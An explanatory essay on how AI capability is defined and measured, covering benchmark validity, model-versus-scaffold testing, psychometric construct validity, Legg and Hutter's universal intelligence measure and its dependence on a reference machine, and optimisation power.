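# Defining and measuring AI capability as the power to reach goals

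## What capability means and how AI systems are tested

An artificial intelligence (AI) system's capability is what it can do, such as solve equations or repair software, under suitable conditions. Developers rely on claims about capability when releasing systems, as do companies when buying them and governments when regulating them. Most of these claims are based on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Each benchmark produces a numerical score that people can use to compare systems.

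People who discuss where AI is heading often use "more capable" in a broader sense, to mean having more general power to bring about chosen outcomes in many environments, including ones nobody foresaw. Whether benchmark scores track that power is an open question, and the methods for answering it are new. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an early-2026 notice from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices for valid AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

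### Capability and performance

Performance is what a system did on a given task under given conditions. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished a human speaker's competence (what the speaker knows) from performance (what the speaker does with that knowledge). Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, explains the distinction with slips of the tongue. A native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, yet they stare longer at objects that float without support, which suggests that poor motor control explains the dropping. Other failures do reflect a lack of competence. Researchers taught the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky sign language because his vocal tract was unsuited to speech, but he still never mastered the grammar. A failed task alone is not enough to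 tell which kind of failure occurred, so testers have to change the test and try again.

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, treat capability as a disposition, like the fragility of a wine glass. An intact glass on a shelf is fragile because it would break if something struck it hard enough. They write the disposition as a conditional probability,

$$p(v \mid \pi, \theta),$$

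where $v$ is the behaviour of interest, $\pi$ the features of the situation and $\theta$ the properties of the system. To measure arithmetic on this account, an evaluator keeps the system the same, raises the number of digits in the sums, and records how the chance of a correct answer changes. An average score discards that curve. The same authors separate capability, which shows in how behaviour varies with difficulty, from propensity, which shows in how behaviour varies with incentives. A system could be able to produce a harmful chemical recipe and never do so in any test that ethics permits.

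In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose instead that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they take no stand on whether models are agents. Their running example is Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries. One correct verdict could be luck, and wrong verdicts in a badly lit room do not show that he lacks the skill. Even a perfect record can mislead, because Kevin may have memorised these particular vases, or he may be picking out the shabbiest ones, which happen to be the forgeries. Similarly, a language model instructed to answer "57" to every question gets 23 + 34 right without doing any addition.

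Engineers tend to use simpler definitions. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a consistent pattern of behaviour across groups of similar test items, so one failed item is only an observation. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when the average score stays well above a baseline across prompts and small rewordings. It also distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can draw out, from absent ones, which require training. These definitions are easier to apply, but they would count Kevin, who memorised his vases, as capable until someone tested him on new ones.

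"Suitable conditions" also leaves open how much effort goes into elicitation, the attempt to get a system to show its best performance through prompts, tools, training or spending. More effort often raises the score. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute on simulated computer networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so a score from such a test is a lower bound on what the system can do.

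The number of attempts matters as well. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes two measures that developers use. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

If a system has a $p = 0.75$ chance of success on each of three independent attempts, it has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once and about a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. The first measure suits a search in which one good solution is enough, while the second suits customer service, where every failure affects a customer.

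### Models, scaffolds and agents

A language model is a function that takes a sequence of tokens and scores the possible next ones. It cannot open a file or send a message by itself. A scaffold, which many developers call a harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The model and the scaffold together make an agent, and Anthropic points out that a test of an agent always tests both.

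Whether a model shows an ability at all can depend on the scaffold, or harness, it runs in. OpenAI gives the example of a harness that saves progress and retries failed actions, which may let a model finish a long task that it never completes in a simpler setup. On OpenAI's cybersecurity exercises, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness used compaction, which preserves the relevant context as a run grows longer.

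A test can measure the capability of a model alone or of the whole agent, which includes the scaffold of software around the model. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to putting a glass in a padded box. The glass is as fragile as before, but the glass and box together are much harder to break. They see no universally correct choice of what to test, as long as evaluators state which they tested. Harding and Sharadin draw the boundary at the core function and treat the rest as background conditions, but they concede that a sufficiently complex scaffold in effect creates a new model. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) ties the choice to the purpose of the evaluation. Someone deciding what to deploy needs results for the whole agent, while someone asking whether models have improved needs to compare them inside the same scaffold. Otherwise, a report that a system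 is "more capable" can be true of the agent even though the model inside it has not changed.

### Static and agentic evaluation

A static evaluation is a test whose tasks and scoring rules are fixed before the system runs. The familiar kind works like a written exam. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, describes it as having a fixed input, an output that the evaluator judges once, and an environment that does not change in response to the model's actions. In an agentic evaluation, the system takes many actions with tools and sees their results before it acts again. The scorer can then inspect the outcome instead of relying on what the system says. For example, if an agent reports that it has booked a flight, the test can check whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

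These categories overlap, and treating them as opposites causes much confusion. A fixed suite of interactive tasks is static in that its tasks and scoring are set in advance, but what the system sees at each step still depends on what it did earlier. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a study of benchmark design, gives the example of Asuka-Bench, which has 50 fixed web-development tasks but lets a coding agent revise its work after feedback from a browser. The study cautions against describing static and interactive testing as successive eras.

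Some tests can move from one group to the other. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) uses the label "modified-agentic" for benchmarks that were designed for single answers but give measurably different results once a model can work in the underlying environment. These are typically coding tests, where a terminal lets the model run its program and fix the errors.

Removing interaction from a test also affects its results. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) converted 120 interactive assistance tasks into static ones with the same scenes and goals, replacing the live environment with a fixed sequence of images. The static versions inflated the scores of eight models. Models also solved many tasks in only one form, sometimes the static and sometimes the interactive, so the effect was not just a constant increase in scores.

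Interactive tests are still limited by scoring rules written in advance. In one flight-booking task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 failed under the scoring rule because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the test's designers had planned for.

### Latent variables and validity

Nobody can look at a capability directly. Statisticians call such a quantity a latent variable and infer it from a pattern of scores. The simplest model of this kind, the Rasch model, gives each system an ability $\theta$ and each test item a difficulty $b$, and sets

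$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{e^{\theta-b}}{1+e^{\theta-b}}.$$

A system whose ability $\theta$ equals an item's difficulty succeeds half the time, and a system whose ability is one unit higher succeeds about 73% of the time. The statistician estimates ability and difficulty from a table of successes and failures, but this procedure doesn't show what $\theta$ is an ability to do. Voudouris and colleagues object that high difficulty then means only that many systems failed the item, and that the estimates shift when the set of tested systems changes.

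Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, used the word construct for an attribute, such as anxiety or intelligence, that a psychologist postulates and assumes to show up in test performance. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the construct the test is named after. Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts results outside the test. A score can have one kind of validity without the other. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an employer has no interest in whether a worker can manipulate blocks, yet a block test may predict something the employer does care about.

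Suppose pupils sit two versions of a school mathematics test, made of long word problems, a week apart. They finish in nearly the same order both times, so the test is reliable. But a teacher who goes through the wrong answers finds that most came from misreading the question, which means the test has been ranking the pupils largely by how well they read. Cronbach and Meehl mention misreadings of this kind as a reason to reinterpret a low score.

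*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes two checks that would have revealed the fault. Convergent validity means that different methods of measuring the same thing agree, so scores on the word problems should agree with scores on, for example, a test of spoken sums. Discriminant validity means that a test's scores don't agree too closely with measures of something else, here a reading test. The word problems could fail both checks and still have predictive validity, since good readers may well earn better marks the following year.

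Campbell and Fiske gave a real example, the George Washington Social Intelligence Test. Three of its parts, on memory, comprehension and vocabulary, correlated with one another at only .23 to .31, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Their correlations with the matching parts of a test of general mental alertness were .31 to .48. The scores gave no evidence that social intelligence is a separate trait.

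Validity comes in degrees, and researchers can sometimes put bounds on it. Cronbach and Meehl suppose a creativity test that correlates .40 with arithmetic knowledge. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, at least $.40^2$, or 16%, of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with a laboratory task that calls for some creativity, this suggests, tentatively, that at least 36% is relevant. The relevant share then lies between 36% and 84%.

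AI researchers often skip these steps. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that they report benchmark results as if these were general capabilities. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, note that just under half of the 445 benchmarks in one review had no reported construct validation. Voudouris and colleagues compare a benchmark average to measuring the temperature of tea with eight improvised indicators, such as whether a piece of chocolate melts or a hand flinches. If five of the eight are positive, the tea has a temperature of "62.5%". Hotter tea gets a higher number, but a different set of indicators would give the same tea a different number.

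Comparing crude AI benchmarks to early temperature measurement is fair. In Cronbach and Meehl's account, people first judged heat by touch, then found that a column of mercury tracked their judgements and gave more regular results. The theory that explained the mercury came last. The comparison shows that a crude benchmark could be an early stage of measurement, but to show that it is one, researchers have to get more regular results and develop a theory that explains them.

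### Why a test score may miss the power to reach goals

The doubt about benchmarks can now take the form of an argument.

1. What matters about a system is its power to reach goals in many situations.
2. That power depends on several skills working together.
3. Those skills may not be observable one at a time.
4. A fixed test samples few situations.
5. So a score on a fixed test may not reveal the power.

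The claim that skills work together is the easiest to accept. *Decomposing agency: capabilities without desires* gives the example of making tea. Besides the goal, the tea-maker needs hands and legs, knowledge of where the kettle is, and a plan for getting to it. If no tea appears, an observer cannot tell from the empty cup which of these was missing. The essay does not assume that they are separable parts.

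Abilities can sometimes be separated, however. Cronbach and Meehl report that a researcher who studied how people worked through the US Navy's Relative Movement Test found that it involved two abilities, spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) uses a more direct method for AI, testing a model on a step of a task three times: with no help, with correct answers to the earlier steps, and with corrupted answers to them. The score with correct answers isolates the step from earlier failures, but only from failures in the prerequisites that the experimenters thought to list.

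A test can sample only a few situations if they represent the rest well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) that benchmark scores correlate strongly even across different subjects. If a common underlying ability produces this correlation, a modest sample of tasks could be informative about many others. But the correlation may exist because developers work on every subject before each release, in which case it would not indicate how well a system performs in a subject they neglected. Epoch AI leaves the question open. It adds that tests before release would not establish the limits of a system's capabilities if the system could improve through repeated attempts in use.

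The conclusion is qualified by "may not", so evidence can overturn it in a particular case. A test that predicted success in new situations would be useful even if nobody could name the skills behind the score. A buyer who wants invoices transcribed can also reject the opening premise and test the system on invoices.

There are four main views of what AI capability is. The first is that it is a general power to bring about outcomes, which proposed measures of universal intelligence and optimisation power are meant to quantify. The second is that it is a profile of abilities, so a system can be strong in mathematics and weak in planning, and no single figure can sum it up. The third is that real power depends largely on the tools, money and authority available to a system. The fourth and most sceptical view is that capability has no single true scale, and that which of two systems counts as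 more capable depends on the tasks and conditions chosen.

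## Capability as a general power to reach goals

In the broadest view, capability is the power to bring about chosen outcomes, whatever they are, in whatever situation a system meets. After comparing psychologists' definitions of intelligence, Legg and Hutter (2007) wrote in *Universal Intelligence*: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ..." An agent here is anything that takes in information and acts, such as a person, a rat or a program. What they call intelligence is capability in this broad sense, and they gave a formula for it.

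### The case for the view

This kind of definition leaves out how a mind is built. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends the omission by comparing intelligence to an engine. Rocket engines, electric motors and hamster muscles have almost no parts in common, but all count as engines because they turn some other form of energy into motion. Likewise, anything that does the work of intelligence is intelligent, whether it runs on neurons or silicon. Such a definition helps when comparing AI systems with people, because their senses, speed and internal workings are so different that a test built around human faculties could miss what a machine does well.

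Legg and Hutter also avoid listing the skills that intelligence requires. Reasoning, planning and learning from experience help an agent reach goals, so an agent without them would do badly in some environments and get a lower score. The definition therefore covers these skills without naming them, along with any that humans lack. Nobody needs to observe the skills separately, because the score depends only on their combined result.

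The goal can also be anything. Legg and Hutter quote the psychologist Robert Sternberg, who describes intelligence as skill in achieving whatever a person wants, which may be good grades for one person and a basketball career for another.

The view also fits what people hope for and fear from AI. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) mention hopes for progress on cancer and climate change, and warnings of mass unemployment and human extinction. These are all outcomes in the world, and someone worried about extinction has little reason to ask whether an AI that caused it would really understand what it was doing.

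Some philosophers think understanding matters a great deal. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. It would seem intelligent without doing anything most people would call thinking. Legg and Hutter reply that a machine that succeeds in a huge range of environments is powerful, and that they don't care how it does so. They say the same about John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a system that gives the right answers without understanding them. If understanding improves performance in some environment, their measure already includes it.

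That reply works for the definition because the definition covers every environment, but it works less well for a finite test. A table of the test's answers would get full marks and fail everywhere else, like the vase sorter who has memorised the vases in front of him. A tester who can't try every environment therefore has a reason to look inside the machine.

### The formula for universal intelligence

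Legg and Hutter took their set-up from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. At each step, the agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent earns a reward if it correctly guesses how many will come up heads. Guessing one head is best if the coins are fair. If they are biased, an agent that keeps count will notice and switch to a better guess. The rewards define the goal, so a tester can set any goal by deciding what earns a reward, even for an agent that understands no language.

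An agent's universal intelligence is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that turns everything seen so far into a next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, including its rule for giving rewards.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. Random environments qualify if a computer can calculate the probabilities.
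- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity because a short program can print them. A random string of that length almost certainly has no short program.
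- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They illustrate it with a standard intelligence-test puzzle, in which the test-taker has to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone says 10, although the formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also produces the first four numbers and then gives 58. Under their weights, agents that expect simple patterns do better on average.

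Complexity here differs from difficulty, because an environment with an intricate structure can be very easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. One that keeps a table of which actions have paid off scores higher, and one that also takes earlier moves into account scores higher still. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores below the agent that keeps a table, because it is useless in almost every environment except chess. AIXI, a theoretical agent, scores highest. It considers every computable environment it might be in, weights each one as the formula does, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI. None can calculate the exact scores either, because there is no general procedure for finding the shortest program.

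### The choice of reference machine

A small example shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose there are only three environments, and two agents earn these rewards in them:

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1/2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Y | 2 | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Z | 3 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

$$\Upsilon(A)=\tfrac12(1.0)+\tfrac14(0.2)+\tfrac18(0.2)=0.575$$

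$$\Upsilon(B)=\tfrac12(0.4)+\tfrac14(0.9)+\tfrac18(0.9)=0.5375$$

A wins, although B does much better in two of the three environments. If we swap the complexities of X and Z, so that X has complexity 3 and Z has complexity 1, B wins by 0.725 to 0.275. This swap changes only the lengths of the descriptions, not how the agents behave.

Changing the reference machine can change the weights of environments, because a reference machine is in effect a programming language, and a program that is short in one language may be long in another. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) gives the example of Lisp and Prolog. Environments built from lists would have short programs on a Lisp-like machine, and so large weights, while a Prolog-like machine would favor environments with logical rules.

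Switching from one universal machine to another changes the complexity of anything by at most the length of a translation program, because any universal machine can imitate any other by running one. Mathematicians call this the invariance theorem. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains, a different machine changes the number of mistakes in predicting a computable sequence only by a constant, which matters less and less as the sequence goes on. In the formula for universal intelligence, however, complexity is an exponent, so small changes in it can have large effects. No complexity in the example above changed by more than 2 bits, and a translator of only 10 bits can multiply or divide an environment's weight by as much as 1,024.

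Legg and Hutter knew about the problem. They expected switching between simple machines to have only a minor effect for highly intelligent agents, but conceded that nobody had found an elegant way to single out one machine. Eight years later, Hutter and a co-author showed that the effect could be large.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a suitable choice of machine can move AIXI from the top of the scale to almost the bottom. They find AIXI's first action and build an environment that gives no reward forever after that action and full reward forever after any other. A computer can easily simulate this environment, so the sum includes it. If the chosen machine gives it 99% of the total weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.99.

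A second construction changes the machine that AIXI uses to form its expectations and keeps the measure the same. On this machine, AIXI starts out nearly certain that any departure from some fixed policy leads to zero reward forever. It therefore follows the policy, even a terrible one, as long as that yields even a little reward, and it never learns that its belief is false. The same construction yields a measure on which an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can.

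Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, and nobody would choose them on purpose, but "natural" is hard to define. One attempt looked for a stable ranking of machines by how easily they imitate one another, but no such ranking exists. Another idea is to accept only machines with a short translator to and from a standard machine, but the standard must still be chosen, and the rule might not exclude the bad cases. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, the machine that makes AIXI follow a fixed policy could run an ordinary machine's programs with about 7 extra bits when the threshold for a tolerable reward is 1%. The translator in the other direction grows with the complexity of the policy, so it may also be short for a policy as simple as "do nothing".

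Later work still depends on the choice of machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges that its theory replaces an arbitrary set of starting beliefs with an arbitrary machine. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that trained predictors keep their average-case guarantees when the machine changes, but with constants that grow exponentially with the length of the translator between machines. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) only partly describes natural machines, stating that a class of them suited to learning can't allow arbitrary weights.

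*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) instead suggests that everyone agree on one "Schelling point" machine, meaning one that people settle on because they expect others to do the same. This convention would make scores comparable between laboratories. But changing the machine can change which of two agents is rated more intelligent, unlike a switch from metres to feet, which never changes which of two people is taller. The choice of machine would therefore partly determine the ranking.

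### Why simple environments count for so much

Even with an agreed machine, the weights strongly favour simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 determine nearly the whole score. Running a company would presumably take far more than 100 bits to describe, so a system could become very good at it with hardly any effect on its universal intelligence. This is awkward for a definition meant to capture what people hope for and fear from AI.

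A defender can answer that a system able to run a company would surely pick up simple patterns too. That may be right, but then success in simple environments is an indicator of the power people care about, and someone has to show that the indicator is reliable.

The economists Dominitz and Manski welcome the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but they reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They argue that people differ enormously in what they call simple, and they know of no serious basis for believing that a simpler environment is more likely to be the real one.

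However, designers can only choose which environments a measure of this form favours. It will always depend heavily on some limited group of them, because if infinitely many weights add up to a finite total, all but a finite number of the weights must be tiny.

Ranking agents over all computable environments requires weighting the environments, and the mathematics doesn't determine the weights. Without weights, one agent would rank above another only if it did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent meets this standard, because for any two agents that behave differently, there is an environment that gives one the full reward forever and the other nothing once their behavior diverges.

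### Testing agents in sampled environments

Whether the choice of machine matters in practice is partly an empirical question. Legg and Veness built a working test, which they called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient. They never had to calculate complexity, because they drew programs at random, one symbol at a time. A program of $n$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-n}$, so short programs appear more often and the weighting happens by itself. Each program $p_i$ serves as an environment, and the score is the average reward over $N$ of them:

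$$\hat{\Upsilon}(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{V}^{\pi}_{p_i}.$$

They chose BF, a language with eight commands, as the reference machine and added a ninth command that produces random symbols. They discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 steps of computation in a turn, and about 90% stayed within the limit. Rewards ran from −100 to +100. They ran every program twice, swapping gains and losses the second time, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

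The researchers tested six kinds of learning program, most of them on 10,000 sampled environments. When each environment ran for 100,000 turns, the programs ranked as the researchers expected. Random scored lowest, followed by a program that tracks only the average reward of each action, three versions of a standard method called Q-learning, and MC-AIXI, which approximates AIXI. More planning effort steadily raised MC-AIXI's score, while more memory seemed to stop helping after a point. Using 2, 10 or 20 symbols instead of 5 gave much the same results.

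In shorter runs, MC-AIXI lost its lead. Its complicated model of the world took longer to learn, and attempts to adjust it for short runs failed. Which program was more intelligent therefore depended on how long the test lasted.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The researchers based the expected order on their knowledge of the algorithms, some of which are direct extensions of others, so even a very poor test might have reproduced it. Legg and Veness also tried only one reference machine. They were somewhat hopeful because it was the first one they picked, but they said that others would have to be tested. If the same order held on several unrelated machines, with agents that nobody had ranked beforehand, the choice of reference machine would be much less of a worry in practice.

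Legg and Veness describe a related experiment with a less sensible result. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tested people and a simple Q-learning program in small environments with random transitions, and the people did no better than the program. Legg and Veness suspect that the random structure suited the algorithm. If so, the test left out the kind of environment in which people excel.

One remedy they considered was a reference machine that resembles the real world, with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in, so that likely problems get large weights. They judged it too hard to develop at the time. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) similarly uses a language model as the reference machine. Because a language model has absorbed a great deal of human culture, a rule such as "the kings and queens of England" has a short description on it, but would need an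 enormously long one on a bare mathematical machine.

His test consists of sequences to continue. One language model invents a rule and generates a sequence from it, and the procedure keeps only sequences for which no rival rule of similar simplicity predicts a different continuation. A small model, the reference machine, then tries to continue the sequence with the help of a hint. The difficulty of the item, in bits, is

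$$Kt=\min_{p}\{\,c(p\mid x)+\log_2\tau(p)\,\},$$

where $x$ is the visible part of the sequence, $p$ a hint that works, $c(p\mid x)$ the number of bits needed to encode that hint given the sequence, and $\tau(p)$ the number of tokens the small model processes. A hint that is hard to guess makes an item difficult, and so does a long calculation. Because the procedure starts from the answer, a weak model can certify items that much stronger models can't solve.

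With the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B as the reference, 51 of 151 items passed every check. Twelve language models then took the test, and success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. Ten of these models also had a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a statistical summary of results from many benchmarks. For those ten, the test's measure of ability, which is based on complexity theory, roughly agreed with the index, with a correlation of 0.76.

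The choice of reference machine still affected the results. With Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, the fitted success rate of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell to one third at 94 bits, compared with 105 bits for Claude Haiku 4.5. With Phi-4, another model of the same size, Gemini led by 125 bits to 97. The two machines certified different items, and only a few of them, so part of the reversal may be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol came first on both machines, and the two smallest models came last on both. Legg and Hutter had predicted roughly this pattern for reasonable machines, with large gaps persisting even if the order of closely matched models changes.

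Sequences also fall far short of covering a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter criticised an earlier version of this test because the person or program taking it only watches and predicts, and Legg and Veness added that it leaves out exploration. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges the restriction and proposes small games as the next step.

### Optimisation power

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky approached the same idea through the outcome that an agent achieves. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he reasons that a powerful mind will steer the world into states that it ranks highly. To measure how well it has done, list the possible outcomes in order of preference, count those at least as good as the one that happened, and divide by the total. The smaller the fraction, the smaller the target the agent has hit. Optimisation power is the negative logarithm of that fraction:

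$$OP(x)=-\log_2\frac{\text{number of outcomes at least as good as }x}{\text{number of possible outcomes}}.$$

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of an agent that achieves the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the result counts as $-\log_2(2/8) = 2$ bits of optimisation. The best outcome would count as 3 bits, and a one-in-a-trillion outcome as about 40.

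Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" corresponds to Legg and Hutter's wide range of environments, so a high score in bits in a single field, which a chess program might achieve, isn't enough. "Efficient" refers to the resources an agent uses. Legg and Hutter, by contrast, leave efficiency out of their definition and treat it as a goal for engineers. They remark that nobody would think a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. François Chollet's rival definition makes efficiency in learning new skills central.

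Calculating optimisation power requires knowing what the agent wants. A jumble of heads and tails from thirty coin tosses looks like chance, but it would be a 30-bit achievement for an agent that wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky proposes inferring the agent's preferences from some of the evidence and using them to predict the rest. There is reason to speak of optimisation only if assuming a mind with those preferences improves the predictions enough to outweigh the complexity it adds.

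The calculation also needs a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome without the agent. Counting outcomes treats them all as equally likely, which they seldom are. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one reader observes that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. The same taco should therefore count for more bits in the desert, but calculating how many requires already knowing how hard tacos are to get in each place. The reader concludes that finding the default distribution is "the entire problem". Another replies that the measure is meant to be relative to an observer, because it records how surprised someone would be by the outcome if they believed that nothing was optimising. Two observers could then give the same agent different scores, which is a serious drawback in a scale for comparing AI systems.

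The same reader imagines two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but pressing the first scores vastly more bits. An agent's score therefore depends on its position as well as its skill, and wealth and authority would raise it in the same way.

The measure also uses only the order of the outcomes, not how much better one is than another. With three equally likely outcomes, achieving the second best scores $-\log_2(2/3)$, or about 0.58 bits, whether it is nearly as good as the best or hardly better than the worst. The obvious remedy is to use utilities, numbers that represent how much an agent values each outcome. Utilities have no fixed zero or unit, so adding 100 to all of them or multiplying them all by ten leaves the preferences they represent unchanged. A sound measure should therefore give the same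 result after either change.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes several attempts to measure optimisation, none of which succeeds. One measures the share of the utility expected by default that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, but adding a constant to the utilities changes the result. Another, based on work by John Wentworth, translates utilities into probabilities. Each extra bit then equals one extra unit of utility, so rescaling the utilities rescales the optimisation power.

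A third version measures every utility from the worst outcome. This solves the rescaling problem, but it lets an impossible outcome change the score. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities 0, 9 and 10. The best accounts for 10/19 of the total, which gives it a score of about 0.93 bits. Now add a catastrophe with a utility of minus one million and no chance of happening. Measured from there, the three real outcomes look almost equally good, and the best scores about 1.58 bits. The plain ranking would have given the same score, so the utilities no longer add any information.

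### Prediction and steering

*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* divides the work of intelligence into prediction, which is anticipating what will happen, and steering, which is choosing actions that lead to a particular outcome. The stock market predicts in a narrow field, since today's share prices are a good guide to tomorrow's. The chess program Stockfish steers by choosing moves that lead towards checkmate.

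The split matters for measurement because people can score predictions fairly objectively. Suppose something happens 80% of the time. If a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to what happened, saying 80% scores 0.68 on average and claiming certainty scores 0.8, so the rule rewards overconfidence. If the score is the logarithm of that probability, the forecaster does best by giving their true estimate, and claiming certainty brings an infinite penalty the first time they are wrong. The logarithm also gives the same total whether the forecaster is asked about the weather and the temperature together or separately. Under such a rule, good predictors with the same information tend to converge on similar predictions.

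Steering has no such common answer, because success depends on the agent's goal. A pineapple pizza is a success for someone who wanted pineapple but a mistake for someone who wanted pepperoni. Two opposing generals can be equally skilled and produce opposite results. Steering, like optimisation power, therefore can't be scored without knowing the agent's goal.

In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) compares six families of definitions and arrives at a similar pair. He finds predictive ability the most promising but incomplete, because it doesn't explain how a prediction leads to a benefit, so he adds the ability to benefit from predictions.

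Testers can't measure prediction alone and treat it as the objective half of capability. The page gives one reason, which is that predicting the physical world well may require experiments. Somebody has to plan them, build the equipment and change course when, for example, the magnets turn out to be too weak, and all of this is steering. The scoring rule also doesn't determine which questions to ask. A system could be excellent at forecasting the weather and hopeless at forecasting elections, so its overall score would depend on how many questions of each kind were on the list.

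### A standard to approximate

Defenders of these definitions accept that nobody can use them to calculate capability exactly. Legg and Hutter compare defining intelligence with defining randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity, which no finite set of tests can establish. If mathematicians had defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could have built a regular sequence that passed them all. They kept the strict definition and accepted that their tests would be imperfect. Yudkowsky likewise calls optimisation power a "gold standard", to be used as statisticians use ideal methods of updating beliefs that take too much work to carry out in full.

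The comparison suits AI because developers can train a model on the kinds of question that a benchmark contains. If intelligence were whatever the benchmark measures, such a model would be intelligent by definition. An independent standard makes it possible to say that the model's score has risen without any gain in capability.

But the choice of reference machine can change which of two agents is more intelligent, whereas it can't change whether an infinite sequence is random, because a fixed number of extra bits makes no difference in the long run. Tests of universal intelligence therefore approximate a different quantity for each machine, while mathematicians testing for randomness have a single agreed definition to approximate. This makes the defence strongest for comparisons that come out the same on every reasonable machine, such as the one between a table-keeping learner and an agent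 that acts at random.

Some researchers have kept the idea of breadth but dropped the idea of intelligence. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) argues that evaluators should ask how generally and reliably a model performs, rather than whether it is intelligent. This avoids a dispute over the word "intelligent", but evaluators still need a range of tasks to measure how generally a model performs.

### What a practical test still has to choose

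A tester has to choose how to tell the system its goal. Legg and Hutter use rewards because they can't assume that an agent understands language, and they admit that this mixes solving the task with working out what the task is. Today's language models can read instructions, so a tester can state the goal directly. A system that does well when told the goal may do badly when it has to discover it from feedback, and the definition in words covers both situations.

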